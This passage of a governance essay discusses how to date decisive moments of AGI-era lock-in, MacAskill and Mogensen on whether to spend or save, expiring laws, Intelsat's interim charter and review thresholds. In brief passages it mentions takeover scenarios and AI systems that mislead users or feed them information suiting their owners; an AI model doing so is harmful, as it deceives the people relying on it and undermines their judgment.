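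Governments may have other reasons to build some of the systems that would make a political order last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that AGI could make events move so fast that governments would need to stabilise society just to protect people now alive. Governments might do this by enforcing treaties centrally or constantly checking essential AI systems. Once these measures were in place, making the existing order last much longer might take little extra effort.

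A drifting order could even acquire, by accident, a check that holds later versions to the original. Suppose the supplier of the invented interior ministry's police software releases a new version every year. To avoid disruption, the ministry accepts a version only if it handles ten thousand past cases in the same way as the version before, which is a common precaution in software engineering. In some of those cases, the old software held an unusual command until the supplier had reviewed it, so every later version must do so too. The test now protects the supplier's power, although the ministry meant only to catch bugs. This arrangement would be harder to challenge than an article in a charter, which opponents can campaign to repeal, because they would first have to find out that a software test was keeping it in place.

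## How to date a decisive moment

An order that becomes permanent because of a software test has no signing date, so historians would need another way to date it. Because *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in by a fall in a well-informed observer's uncertainty, one could in principle record the observer's forecast every year and find the year in which uncertainty fell most.

### Uncertainty in bits

Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy. When several outcomes are equally likely, entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which one is true. Four equally likely outcomes take two questions, so their entropy is 2 bits. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the formula is

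H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one outcome. An outcome that is nearly certain adds almost nothing to the total, and neither does one that is nearly impossible.

Suppose a society could end up under elected governments, a line of dictators, a group of AI companies or a council of AI judges, and an observer thinks these four outcomes are equally likely. The observer's uncertainty is then 2 bits. After a month-long convention, the observer gives elected governments a 97% chance and each of the others 1%. Elected governments now contribute about 0.043 bits of uncertainty and each of the others about 0.066, for a total of about 0.24. The convention has therefore removed about 1.76 bits.

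A second society reaches the same forecast through twenty years of drift. If entropy falls evenly, the drop is about 0.09 bits a year, and no year stands out. The convention removed 240 times as much uncertainty in its month as drift did in any month, but over a twenty-year period the two societies look the same. A historian who worked in centuries would see one abrupt change in each, while one who timed the convention by the hour might find that most of its hours settled nothing. Whether there was a decisive moment therefore depends on the interval used, and the formula doesn't determine which interval to use.

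The choice of unit also affects which years look decisive. If the second society loses the same number of bits each year, the probability of elected government rises from 25% to about 78% in the first ten years, and only from 78% to 97% in the next ten. If the probability rose by an equal 3.6 points each year instead, entropy would fall by about 0.005 bits in the first year and 0.21 in the last. The last year would look more than forty times as important as the first, but only because entropy is calculated with logarithms.

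Entropy also doesn't measure how much the outcomes differ in value. Suppose four equally likely orders have values of 100, 99, 98 and 0. Ruling out any one of them removes about 0.4 bits of entropy. Ruling out the worthless order also removes nearly all the variance in how good the future might be, but ruling out the one worth 99 increases that variance, because the worthless order becomes more likely. MacAskill uses variance for this reason. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, he estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third, and that most of the reduction will come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

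Entropy can even stay the same through a revolution. If a coup turned a 97% chance of elected government into a 97% chance of dictatorship, entropy would be 0.24 bits both before and after. Measuring uncertainty helps to find periods worth examining, but someone still has to look at what happened in them.

### Uncertainty and leverage

Uncertainty can fall without anyone having had much influence over the result. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) discusses an example from the economist Brian Arthur. Cars arrive on an island with no rule about which side of the road to use. Once slightly more drivers happen to choose one side, others join them for safety, until everyone drives there. The side they settle on may depend on where dogs run into the road. Entropy falls from 1 bit to almost zero, but no driver could have known how to bring about either result.

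Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe politicians often decided which side of the road people drove on. Paris adopted a rule of driving on the right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard to countries including Belgium, Switzerland and Poland. This resolved the same one bit of uncertainty, left or right, but this time a few people had a great deal of leverage over the outcome.

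A convention can also have little leverage if it ratifies a balance of power that already exists. Suppose one company controls the machines that do the work of a country's police and army, and delegates sign a charter giving it the right to control them. Newspapers call the day historic, and the public becomes much less uncertain about who will rule. The well-informed observer already knew about the machines and raises the company's chances of ruling only from 96% to 97%. Letters, newspapers and betting odds record what people believed at the time. A historian who relied on them would find the day when the public learned who ruled, which might be years after it became too late to change the outcome.

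Leverage can be high even when there is little uncertainty. In December 1783, having just won a war, George Washington returned his commission as commander of the army to Congress. Someone who knew him well might have been 97% sure he would do so, in which case the act removed very little uncertainty. But if he had tried to keep power, American government might have developed quite differently. Leverage depends on what would follow from each of the actions people could take, including very unlikely ones.

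One way to measure how decisive a choice is is to compare the observer's forecasts under each option. If the chance of elected government would be 97% if a delegate voted one way and 40% if the delegate voted the other way, the vote makes a difference of 57 percentage points, however predictable the delegate is. Capoccia's *Critical junctures* (2016) uses that term for uncertain situations in which important people's decisions determine which path an institution takes. This definition includes the convention and excludes the island, but it doesn't fit Washington's resignation well if everyone knew what he would do.

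### Three dates for one transfer

Historians who agree that power changed hands may still be dating different things. The point of no return is when people who want another outcome lose the ability to bring it about. The transfer of control is when the new holder starts to decide what actually happens. Recognition is when officials or the public accept that control has moved.

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people trying to reduce the risks of AI should care most about the point of no return, which may come years before the milestones forecasters usually discuss. In one of his scenarios, businesses build narrow AI systems into the economy, and economic and political pressures then prevent a change of course. In another, persuasion tools split the public into factions that can no longer consider the danger seriously. Neither scenario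 requires an AI system to have taken power by then. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose their influence over several years rather than in one day.

The example of the invented interior ministry includes all three dates. The new government recognised the supplier's control in the thirtieth year, when it tried to reverse a policing policy and could not. Control had moved earlier, when officials began routinely waiting for the supplier's review. The point of no return may have come when the last person who could run the police without the software retired, which probably drew little notice. Historians may therefore agree on all the facts and still give different years for the transfer.

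The dates do not always fall in this order. Britain and China agreed in 1984 that China would take over Hong Kong in 1997, so recognition came thirteen years before the transfer. Recognition can also be part of the transfer. If Hart is right that law rests on what officials accept, a court that accepts a new source of authority helps to create that authority.

### When Australia became independent

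Australia's separation from Britain is a good test of these distinctions because it is well documented and involved no war. Australia was plainly part of the British Empire in 1900, when the British Parliament enacted the Australian Constitution, and plainly independent by the end of 1986. Four dates in between have some claim to be the decisive one.

| Year | What changed | What Britain could still do |
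|---|---|---|
| 1926 | An imperial conference declared Britain and its dominions equal in status | Make laws for Australia |
| 1931 | The Statute of Westminster limited Britain to making laws for a dominion at its request and with its consent | Make laws for Australia as before, until Australia adopted the statute |
| 1942 | Australia adopted the statute | Make laws for the Australian states, advise the monarch on their governors and hear appeals from their courts |
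| 1986 | The Australia Acts, passed in both countries, ended these powers | Nothing of practical importance |

The change that followed the 1926 conference did not alter the Constitution's text. The Constitution still contains a clause that lets the monarch disallow any federal law within a year of its approval. In 1900 the monarch would have done so on the advice of British ministers. In 1929 an Australian royal commission reported that constitutional practice no longer let British ministers give advice on Australian affairs against the wishes of Australian ministers. The 1942 law is also hard to date, because Parliament backdated it to 3 September 1939, when Australia entered the Second World War.

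In October 1998 voters in Queensland elected Heather Hill to the Senate. She had moved from Britain as a child and become an Australian citizen that January, but had not given up her British citizenship. Her election was challenged in court because the Constitution bars citizens of a "foreign power" from Parliament. Everyone agreed that Britain had not been a foreign power when the Constitution came into force, so the judges had to decide whether it had become one since.

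In the High Court of Australia's *Sue v Hill* (1999), four of the seven judges held that Britain had become a foreign power, and that Hill had not been duly elected. Three of them wrote jointly that they did not need to decide when Britain first became foreign, but that as far as making laws was concerned, it had been foreign "at least since 1986". The fourth, Mary Gaudron, wrote that Australia had become a sovereign, independent nation "at the very latest" with the Australia Acts.

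The majority therefore fixed the latest possible date and left the actual one open. That was enough to decide Hill's case, because she stood for election twelve years after the Acts. If she had stood in 1950, the same judges would have had to look much more closely at what had changed in 1926, 1931 and 1942. How precisely a transfer of power needs to be dated depends on what the date is for.

The other three judges thought the court had no jurisdiction over the case. One of them, Ian Callinan, was inclined to reject the argument that Britain had gradually become a foreign power, though he gave no final view. He objected that nobody could name the law or event that had completed the process, so citizens could not know when they had to choose between a British passport and a seat in Parliament. A criminal statute also used the words "foreign power", so anyone who held a document useful to Britain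 might have been committing an offence for years without knowing it. In practice, he wrote, the defining event could only be the court's own ruling.

Callinan was right that people need to know in advance which rules apply to them, but his point is about recognising independence. A ruling in 1999 could settle Britain's status under Australian law, but no British minister or legislator had been governing Australia in 1998. Dating independence to the ruling would put it at least thirteen years too late.

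Control passed from British to Australian ministers in stages. Australian ministers had gained control over the appointment of governors-general by about 1931, but British ministers kept their role in appointing state governors until 1986. Recognition also came in stages, with the royal commission recognising part of the change in 1929, long before the rest had happened.

The point of no return is the hardest of the three to find. Gaudron quoted an earlier chief justice, Garfield Barwick, who called the progression from colony to nation inevitable and saw signs of it in the original Constitution, which gave the new federal government powers over defence and external affairs. If he was right, none of the four dates in the table was decisive. But it is easy to call something inevitable in hindsight, and a different outcome to either world war might have changed Australia's path. Still, 1986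 is clearly the weakest candidate. Although the Australia Acts took effect at an exact time, 5 a.m. Greenwich time on 3 March, hardly any uncertainty about the outcome remained by then.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In Australia, the people losing control mostly gave it up, but a group that has just gained power may use it to make sure it never has to give it up. Leaders may stay in power indefinitely without ever adopting a permanent arrangement if they reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, where they use ten secure years to secure twenty more, then forty.

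Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of surviving every period is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which settles at about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, the chance is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each period. After ten periods it is about 35%, and it goes on falling towards zero.

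| Risk of losing power in each period | Chance of lasting ten periods | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 0% |
| 10% every time | 35% | 0% |

Rulers have a chance of lasting forever only if the risks in all the periods add up to a finite total. Risks that start at 10% and halve each period add up to 20%. In the middle row, the risks are 10% divided by one, two, three and so on. They keep falling, but their total still grows without limit, though very slowly.

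Each period also lasts twice as long as the one before, so a constant 10% risk per period means that the risk per year halves from one period to the next. Rulers who became steadily more secure could therefore still be certain to fall eventually. But ten such periods last 10,230 years, and a 35% chance of ruling for that long would be alarming enough. For most purposes, the difference between 81% and 74% matters more than whether the rulers would stay in power for ever or almost for ever.

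Rulers would have to deal with several sources of risk, which in the past included death. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged, since most seem to fall for other reasons first. If that is right, medicine alone would not make the risks halve each time. Rulers would also have to protect themselves from coups and foreign enemies, and loyal AI systems could make the largest difference there.

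The decisive date can come before any permanent arrangement exists. Suppose two factions each have a 50% chance of winning control of the first ten years, and the winner's risk of losing power then halves from each period to the next. Before the contest, each faction has about a 41% chance of ruling forever. Winning raises a faction's chance to 81%. Surviving the first ten years raises it to 90%, and surviving the next twenty raises it to 95%. The largest change comes from winning the first decade, though the people involved might think only that decade was at stake.

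If the risk stayed at 10% per period, winning that struggle would not affect who ruled in the very long run. The winner would eventually fall, and what came next would depend on other things. To know whether the first decade was decisive, the observer would therefore need to know how the risk would change, which the people living through it would find hardest to judge. MacAskill thinks escape velocity is probably already achievable, given how soon AGI may arrive. If he is right, the first period could begin before any AGI-enforced institutions exist.

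Societies could also become fixed without anyone pursuing such a strategy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has a constant yearly chance of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1% a year, the probability is 63% within a century and over 99% within five hundred years. A forecaster could then be confident that lock-in would happen but have no reason to expect it in any particular year.

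### Critical junctures

Political scientists who study where institutions come from call some periods "critical junctures." Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect an outcome than they are before or after it. "Short" here means short compared with the process that the juncture starts, so a decade might be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year.

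This partly answers the question of which interval to use. Twenty years of drift could count as short if the resulting order lasted a thousand years. But if an order might last millions of years, almost any stretch of history is short by comparison, so the requirement excludes very little. Whether those twenty years were decisive then depends mostly on the other half of the definition, which requires that choices mattered more during them than in the decades around them.

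Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that slow, cumulative causes usually meet that condition. If many small changes make an outcome steadily more likely, there may be no short period when a decision matters much more than it would have earlier. The process may still end suddenly when it crosses a threshold, as when a government discovers that it can no longer run its own police. They call this a tipping point, not a critical juncture. Someone might have prevented it by acting just beforehand, but the same action might also have worked years earlier.

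They also insist that a juncture is critical for a particular outcome. A period that transforms a country's parties may leave its courts untouched. An intelligence explosion could likewise be decisive for who commands armies but matter little for how families inherit property. Anyone asking whether the arrival of AGI will be a decisive moment has to say which outcome they mean, because the answer may differ for each.

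To compare rival claims, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest scoring junctures on two measures. The first is how much the juncture raised the probability of the outcome and how close to certainty it left that outcome. The second, which they call temporal leverage, is the ratio of how long the effects lasted to how long the juncture lasted. Despite its name, this ratio measures duration, not influence. They take its logarithm so that junctures in the distant past do not automatically score highest. By this standard, a decision that raised a probability from 10% to 60% years before the outcome can be more critical than one that raised it from 90% to 95% a few hours before.

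The convention and the drift both raise the chance of elected government from 25% to 97%, so their scores differ only because of their duration. If the order lasts a thousand years, its effects last 12,000 times as long as the one-month convention and fifty times as long as the twenty years of drift. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 9.4 and 3.9. If the score is the product of its two parts, the convention is about 2.4 times as critical as the drift, a much smaller gap than the factor of 240 in the monthly comparison. Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate such scores. They offer the formula to make people state what they already assume when they call one event more important than another. Like entropy, the formula does not show whether anybody's choice caused a large jump in probability.

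Their approach does handle one case that entropy misses. Suppose the existing order has a 97% chance of surviving, a crisis reduces this to 25% for a month, and the delegates then decide to keep the order. The forecasts before and after the crisis would show no change. Capoccia and Kelemen measure from the lowest point during the crisis, so they would count the month as highly critical. They argue that historians who look only for change will overlook such near misses and misjudge what causes change. Capoccia's own study of Europe between the world wars therefore included democracies that came close to collapse and survived.

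### No exact date, or no decisive period

The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence that a decisive period never happened. Australia was not independent in 1901 and was independent in 1999, and the judges' reluctance to name the year it became independent doesn't cast doubt on either fact.

If leverage had been about the same all along, that would be better evidence against a decisive period than disagreement about its dates. Suppose a campaign of a given size could change the long-run chance of elected government by a tenth of a percentage point in most years, but by three points in each of the five years after AGI arrives, with a gradual rise beforehand and a gradual decline afterwards. People could disagree about whether the decisive period began when AGI arrived or two years earlier, but neither side would have reason to deny that there was one. If the same campaign could instead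 change the chance by half a point in every year for three centuries, the dispute about dates would have no answer, because no period would differ from the rest.

Twenty years of even drift falls between these cases. No single year stands out, but the period as a whole was decisive if choices made during it had far more effect than choices made in the centuries before and after. People alive at the time would then have had an unusual opportunity to influence governance, spread evenly over the twenty years.

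Some disagreements about dates are about definitions. Capoccia warns in *When do institutions “bite”?* that scholars who have not agreed on what is essential to an institution can argue about whether gradual change has become "transformative" without disagreeing about anything that happened. A lawyer who thinks independence means that no foreign parliament can make your laws will favour 1986 for Australia, while a diplomat who thinks it means conducting your own foreign policy will choose a much earlier date. Once both have said what they are dating, each can accept the other's date without more evidence from the archives.

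Capoccia also describes how people who control when a reform comes up for decision can delay it until the public has lost interest and the coalition behind it has broken up. A government or an AI supplier could do the same with proposals to limit its control by promising one review after another. The period of high leverage would then end without a vote, a ruling or a signature, and historians would have to date its end by working out when meetings could have been called but weren't.

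## What each possibility means for when to act

Reformers have to choose when to act without knowing whether a founding moment will come. Someone who can give money or years of work to the governance of AGI can do so now or wait for a later time that may matter more. The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen have argued about a more general form of this choice.

### MacAskill's case for saving

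MacAskill argued that the present is probably not the hinge of history, and concluded that people who want to help the long-term future should generally invest their resources. He was testing the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

1. Before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who will ever live.
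2. If humanity survives, so many people are still to come that you have only a tiny chance of being among the million most influential.
3. The evidence that people today are so influential is too weak to overcome such a low starting probability.

If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the starting probability is one in a hundred million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favoured the claim by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives evidence that favours its claim by a factor of about three. The arguments about AI and extinction are informal and concern events that have not happened.

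MacAskill adds that anyone who seems to be living at the most important time should suspect a mistake, just as someone dealt a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si had a point, since the king became China's first emperor, but many other advisers must have told their rulers something similar.

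His second argument extends a trend.

1. People have become able to do more good by spending resources directly, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
2. Knowledge and opportunities will continue to grow.
3. The people to whom we can pass our resources will therefore probably do more good with them than we could.

A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, regarded slavery as natural, and had no idea that an asteroid could end civilisation. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed money on to us than spent it on good works, and he thinks our descendants may wish we had done the same for them.

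MacAskill takes seriously some evidence that the present is unusually influential. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a given sum is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across the stars. Economic growth is also too fast to last. At 2% a year, the economy in ten thousand years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. A period of such rapid change is more likely to include the inventions that decide the future. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he sees no strong reason to think they are the people alive now.

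### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen objects that the first argument is about a different claim from Derek Parfit's. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time, but Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might not.

Allowing for extinction enormously raises the starting probability that someone alive today is among the million most influential people from now on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, one in 7,700 of them is among that million. Multiplying by 10% gives one in 77,000, before counting any other possible future. MacAskill's figure for a civilisation that settles part of the galaxy is one in a million trillion, more than ten trillion times lower. The right starting probability is the average of 1/N across all possible futures, where N is the number of people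 in millions. Dividing 1 by the average of N gives a much smaller number, because a few futures with huge populations dominate that average.

Mogensen is right about the arithmetic, but a probability of one in 77,000 is still low. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,500, and statisticians already call a factor of 100 decisive.

His reply to the second argument does more damage.

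1. The choice people face is whether to spend or invest now.
2. The historical trend shows, at most, that direct spending has become more effective.
3. Investing may have become more effective at the same rate.
4. The trend therefore gives no reason to prefer investing.

Mogensen also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count work that changes a society's values as spending. If investment meant any use of resources that benefits the distant future, everything people did for the long-term future would count as investment. Planning for a founding raises the same difficulty. A donor who pays a lawyer to draft an article on who commands automated police has spent the money, but the draft does no good unless delegates use it years later.

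Given Mogensen's reply, no general trend can settle whether to wait. The answer depends on what the money could do at each date, which in turn depends on whether governance is set at a founding moment or drifts gradually.

### Ten years of saving

MacAskill's second argument assumes that knowledge and opportunities grow together. Under gradual drift after AGI, knowledge could grow while opportunities shrink. Reformers would learn more each year about how AI systems affect government, but each new contract, default setting and court ruling would leave them less to decide. A founding moment would instead concentrate opportunities in the few months when delegates need drafts, advice and votes.

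An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A foundation has 100 units of money, which would grow by 5% a year to about 163 units in ten years. If a founding takes place in the tenth year, each unit spent on it does five times as much good as a unit spent now. If the rules have drifted instead, each unit does only a fifth as much. Spending everything now does 100 units of good in either case. Waiting does 814 if there is a founding and 33 if there is drift, so if p is the probability of a founding, waiting is better when

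814p + 33(1 − p) > 100

which is true if a founding is more than about 9% likely. If a founding only doubles the effect of each unit, the threshold is about 23%.

According to these figures, waiting could be better even for someone who thinks drift is much more likely than a founding. But the foundation might have no say in the founding. Governments and AI companies could invite only one another, and the foundation's money might achieve nothing if none of them will accept it. The table shows how likely a founding must be for waiting to be better.

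| Chance that the saver gets a seat | If a founding multiplies the effect by five | If it multiplies the effect by two |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 23% |
| 50% | 18% | 52% |
| 20% | 52% | Waiting is never better |
| 10% | Waiting is never better | Waiting is never better |

A small charity that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting a seat at a founding moment should therefore wait for one only if it thinks one is more likely than not to happen, even if its money would be five times as effective then.

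Someone could also lock in the outcome before the ten years are up. MacAskill treats this risk as a discount on future spending, not as part of what makes a time influential. A 5% annual risk would cancel the growth of the money. With a guaranteed seat and a fivefold effect, the threshold would then rise from 9% to about 17%, counting only the cases in which nobody had locked in the outcome first.

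### Work that has to come first

Even someone certain that a founding moment was coming would have reason to act early, because most of the drafting happens before delegates meet. The US State Department's early draft of the UN Charter is one example. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, is another. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts that the American company chosen to manage the network ordered its first satellite before governments signed the founding agreement.

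Drift also affects who attends a founding and how much power they have there. Within a month of passing its satellite law in 1962, the United States had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. The governments that negotiated allocated votes according to expected use of the satellite network, which they estimated from international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. The United States received about 60% of the votes. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised that they didn't have the technology. Decades of separate decisions about cables and rockets had largely settled the balance of power before negotiations began.

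At a founding after AGI, computing power could give a country influence, as telephone traffic did in 1964. A country that wanted influence would have to build data centres or chip factories years before it knew whether there would be a meeting. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, suggests that democratic allies of the United States do this to prevent one country from holding all the power.

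Early action can also be easier because few people yet have an interest in opposing it. The essay reports a suggestion from Toby Ord that new space laws should make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A legislator could probably add that clause today without much argument. Once a company had a spacecraft ready to leave, it would have a reason to fight the clause.

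Preparation changes the result of the savings example. Suppose a founding is 30% likely and would multiply the effect of money by five, and the foundation has a 20% chance of a seat. Saving all 100 units then does about 72 units of good on average, which is worse than spending them now. But suppose that spending 20 units now on drafts and building relationships with governments raises the chance of a seat to 50%. Saving the other 80 units then does about 116 units of good on average, so the best plan is to spend some of the money now to make the rest useful later.

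### What a saver gains by waiting

Someone who waits may make better decisions. In an example from MacAskill, you have a 60% chance of using a resource well and a person in the future would have an 80% chance, so passing it on makes it a third more effective. With ten years of growth as well, the foundation's 100 units would do as much good as 217 units today if the opportunities stayed as good. Waiting would be better unless the opportunities lost more than about half their value. In the invented case of drift they lose four-fifths, and even perfect knowledge would not make up for that.

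AI advice could increase the gain from waiting. Forethought's proposal for a one-month convention relies partly on delegates having better AI help than anyone has now. Donors could also fund governance research by AI systems just before AGI arrives. MacAskill expects this research to be much cheaper and better than the human research donors pay for today, which is a good reason to hold some money back.

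Advice from AI would be useful only if people in government used it. Procurement rules, worries about privacy and distrust could all stop them. Forethought also describes the opposite danger, that persuasive systems mislead people who rely on them too much, but MacAskill guesses that people are more likely to rely on AI too little. Officials may need years of practice to learn which AI advisers deserve their trust, so part of the preparation has to start early.

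A saver must also know when to stop waiting. The evidence is mixed for the common belief that sudden harm provokes a response while slow harm goes unnoticed. MacAskill wants to declare a start to the intelligence explosion partly because politicians find it easier to act on a sharp change than a gradual one. Yet COVID-19 arrived suddenly, and he judges that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before. The ozone layer thinned over years, but British scientists who had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s drew public attention to the loss when they reported a hole there in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

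If control moves through gradual drift, the public may not recognise it until it is too late for savings to change the result. Anyone saving money for a crisis should therefore pay in the meantime for measurements of whether control is moving.

### Laws that expire

Some measures would be useful whether or not a founding moment comes. One is to make laws and institutions expire unless a legislature renews them. Forethought suggests a term of about twenty years for major new ones, especially those that settle questions people don't yet understand, such as what rights AI systems should have.

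In a letter of September 1789 (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*), Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so no generation may bind the next. Using a French table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. He denied that the power to repeal a law was just as good, because factions, bribery and unfair representation can prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. An expiring law ends unless its supporters renew it.

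His calculation depends on people dying. MacAskill notes that it would not work for an immortal generation, though he thinks that, over a long enough time, we should treat a person's later self as someone else. The pace of change is a better reason for short terms after AGI. If technology advanced ten times as fast, nineteen years' worth of change would take less than two years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a set amount of work. But very short terms would leave legislators little time to see a law's effects.

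Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that frequent revision would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk leaving the country with no government at all. He thought that property would lose value as each deadline approached, and that some obligations should outlast a generation, such as a debt incurred to repel a conquest that would also have harmed people's descendants. MacAskill similarly worries that groups might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever an important agreement came up for renewal.

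Madison saw that legislatures could avoid a gap in the law by renewing laws before they ran out. But if a legislature can't risk a gap, renewal may become automatic. A parliament whose police depend on one supplier's software can't let the law authorising that software lapse, so it will vote for renewal whatever it thinks of the supplier. Each vote would make the arrangement look more legitimate without giving anyone a real choice. Madison believed that people tacitly consent to established laws if they don't object, and a routine renewal shows little more consent than their silence does.

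American surveillance law shows that renewal can be routine for years and then stop. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave investigators wider power to demand business records, but only until the end of 2005, and Congress renewed it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the power to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the wider power lapse. The deadlines helped, but Congress made little use of them until the public knew what the agency was doing.

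Legislators would have more choice if an arrangement could lapse safely. For example, before each vote on renewing police software, a parliament could require the ministry to run the police without it for a week. If the ministry failed, legislators would learn that they could no longer safely refuse renewal. But an expiry clause does nothing about an arrangement that no law or contract mentions, such as a habit of waiting for the supplier's advice.

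### Interim charters

Governments can also sign a charter and agree to replace its terms later. In the Intelsat agreement of 1964, which was openly temporary, European governments accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for an American promise to renegotiate later. The text, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The American government then had three months to call a conference.

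Talks on a permanent agreement began in February 1969, four and a half years after the signing, and governments agreed on a text in May 1971. The agreement came into force on 12 February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). It capped the American share of the vote at 40% and, after a transition that lasted until 1979, took management of the network away from the American company.

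The interim arrangements could have become permanent. Governments aimed to replace them by 1970, but the text kept them in force until a new agreement was ready. American negotiators wanted them to last as long as possible. Forethought explains that everyone expected the United States' technological lead to shrink, so the other members could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. In an AGI project, the leading country's advantage might grow instead, which would give that country less and less reason to negotiate.

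MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is interim. Governments would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner, but the draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes and the United States would have 52%, so it could block any amendment. Five years is also a long time in an intelligence explosion, and by then the project might have become a government in practice, as MacAskill and Hadshar think possible.

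Negotiators could discourage delay by penalising whoever benefits from the interim terms. For example, the leading country might lose five percentage points of its voting share for each year the talks ran past the deadline. The project would keep running, which avoids Madison's gap, but the leader would have a reason to finish the talks. This would work only if the other members could enforce the reduction. MacAskill's proposal would help them by giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that shut down the project's data centres.

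Temporary terms can also limit the permanent ones that follow. The 1964 agreement required any permanent arrangements to protect the members' investments and follow the original aims. Negotiators who want to keep a question open should check whether the interim text already settles part of it.

### Thresholds that force a review

The Intelsat agreement also contained a trigger based on cost rather than a date. Governments expected the network to cost $200 million. If members' contributions were going to exceed $300 million, the members had to hold a special conference before the committee could decide what to do. A trigger like this suits an intelligence explosion better than a fixed date, because nobody knows when the important changes will occur.

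MacAskill suggests similar conditions for space, where limits on claiming resources could take effect once an intelligence explosion begins or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A government worried about drift could agree to review its police software once it handles a fifth of all calls. Like the ozone measurements, such a threshold would turn a gradual change into an event that people could discuss.

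These reviews could become automatic too. The legal limit on US government debt forces Congress to vote whenever borrowing approaches it, and since 1960 Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit more than 75 times. Members who threaten to refuse sometimes win concessions, as they did in 2011, but the limit has not stopped the debt from growing. If Congress refused, the government would default on payments it already owes, so Congress has little choice by the time it votes.

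The threshold for reviewing an AI system should come well before the government depends on it. For example, a ministry can still go back to human dispatchers when software handles a fifth of calls, but it may have dismissed them by the time the software handles nine-tenths. Someone other than the ministry or its supplier should measure this share, since both might prefer to avoid a review.

### Settling how to decide

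MacAskill also suggests settling a process of deliberation rather than a particular outcome. His example in Forethought's essay is the values that developers give AI systems. He argues that a slightly mistaken way of reasoning about morality may correct itself, but a system with slightly mistaken values will probably try to preserve them. Developers therefore have more room for error if they aim for a good process.

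A charter based on this idea would say how people may argue, vote and change their minds, but leave open many questions about AI rights or asteroid mining. MacAskill wants people with different moral views to keep some power, so that they can persuade one another or compromise. Such a charter would make a founding less dangerous, because the founders would need to be right about fewer things.

But rules about process also favour some outcomes. If AI systems could vote, they could multiply so quickly that they would soon hold nearly all the voting power. If they could not, people would decide what AI systems were owed. Delegates could not avoid this choice by calling it procedural. Their choice could also last, because changing how a society makes decisions changes who has power. MacAskill points out that experts have long preferred alternatives to the usual voting method, in which each voter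 picks one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. One alternative is approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Hardly any major institution has switched. If delegates chose a process in a hurry, it could become as hard to change as any outcome they might have chosen.

Deliberation can also decline without any change to the rules, for example if voters rely on AI systems that give them only information that suits the systems' owners, so a charter alone can't protect it. MacAskill suggests an independent agency that would rate AI models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs, including whether they make true but misleading statements. Donors could fund one now, without waiting for governments to agree. Voters could use its ratings even if their country never held a founding, and delegates at a founding would need them to choose AI advisers.
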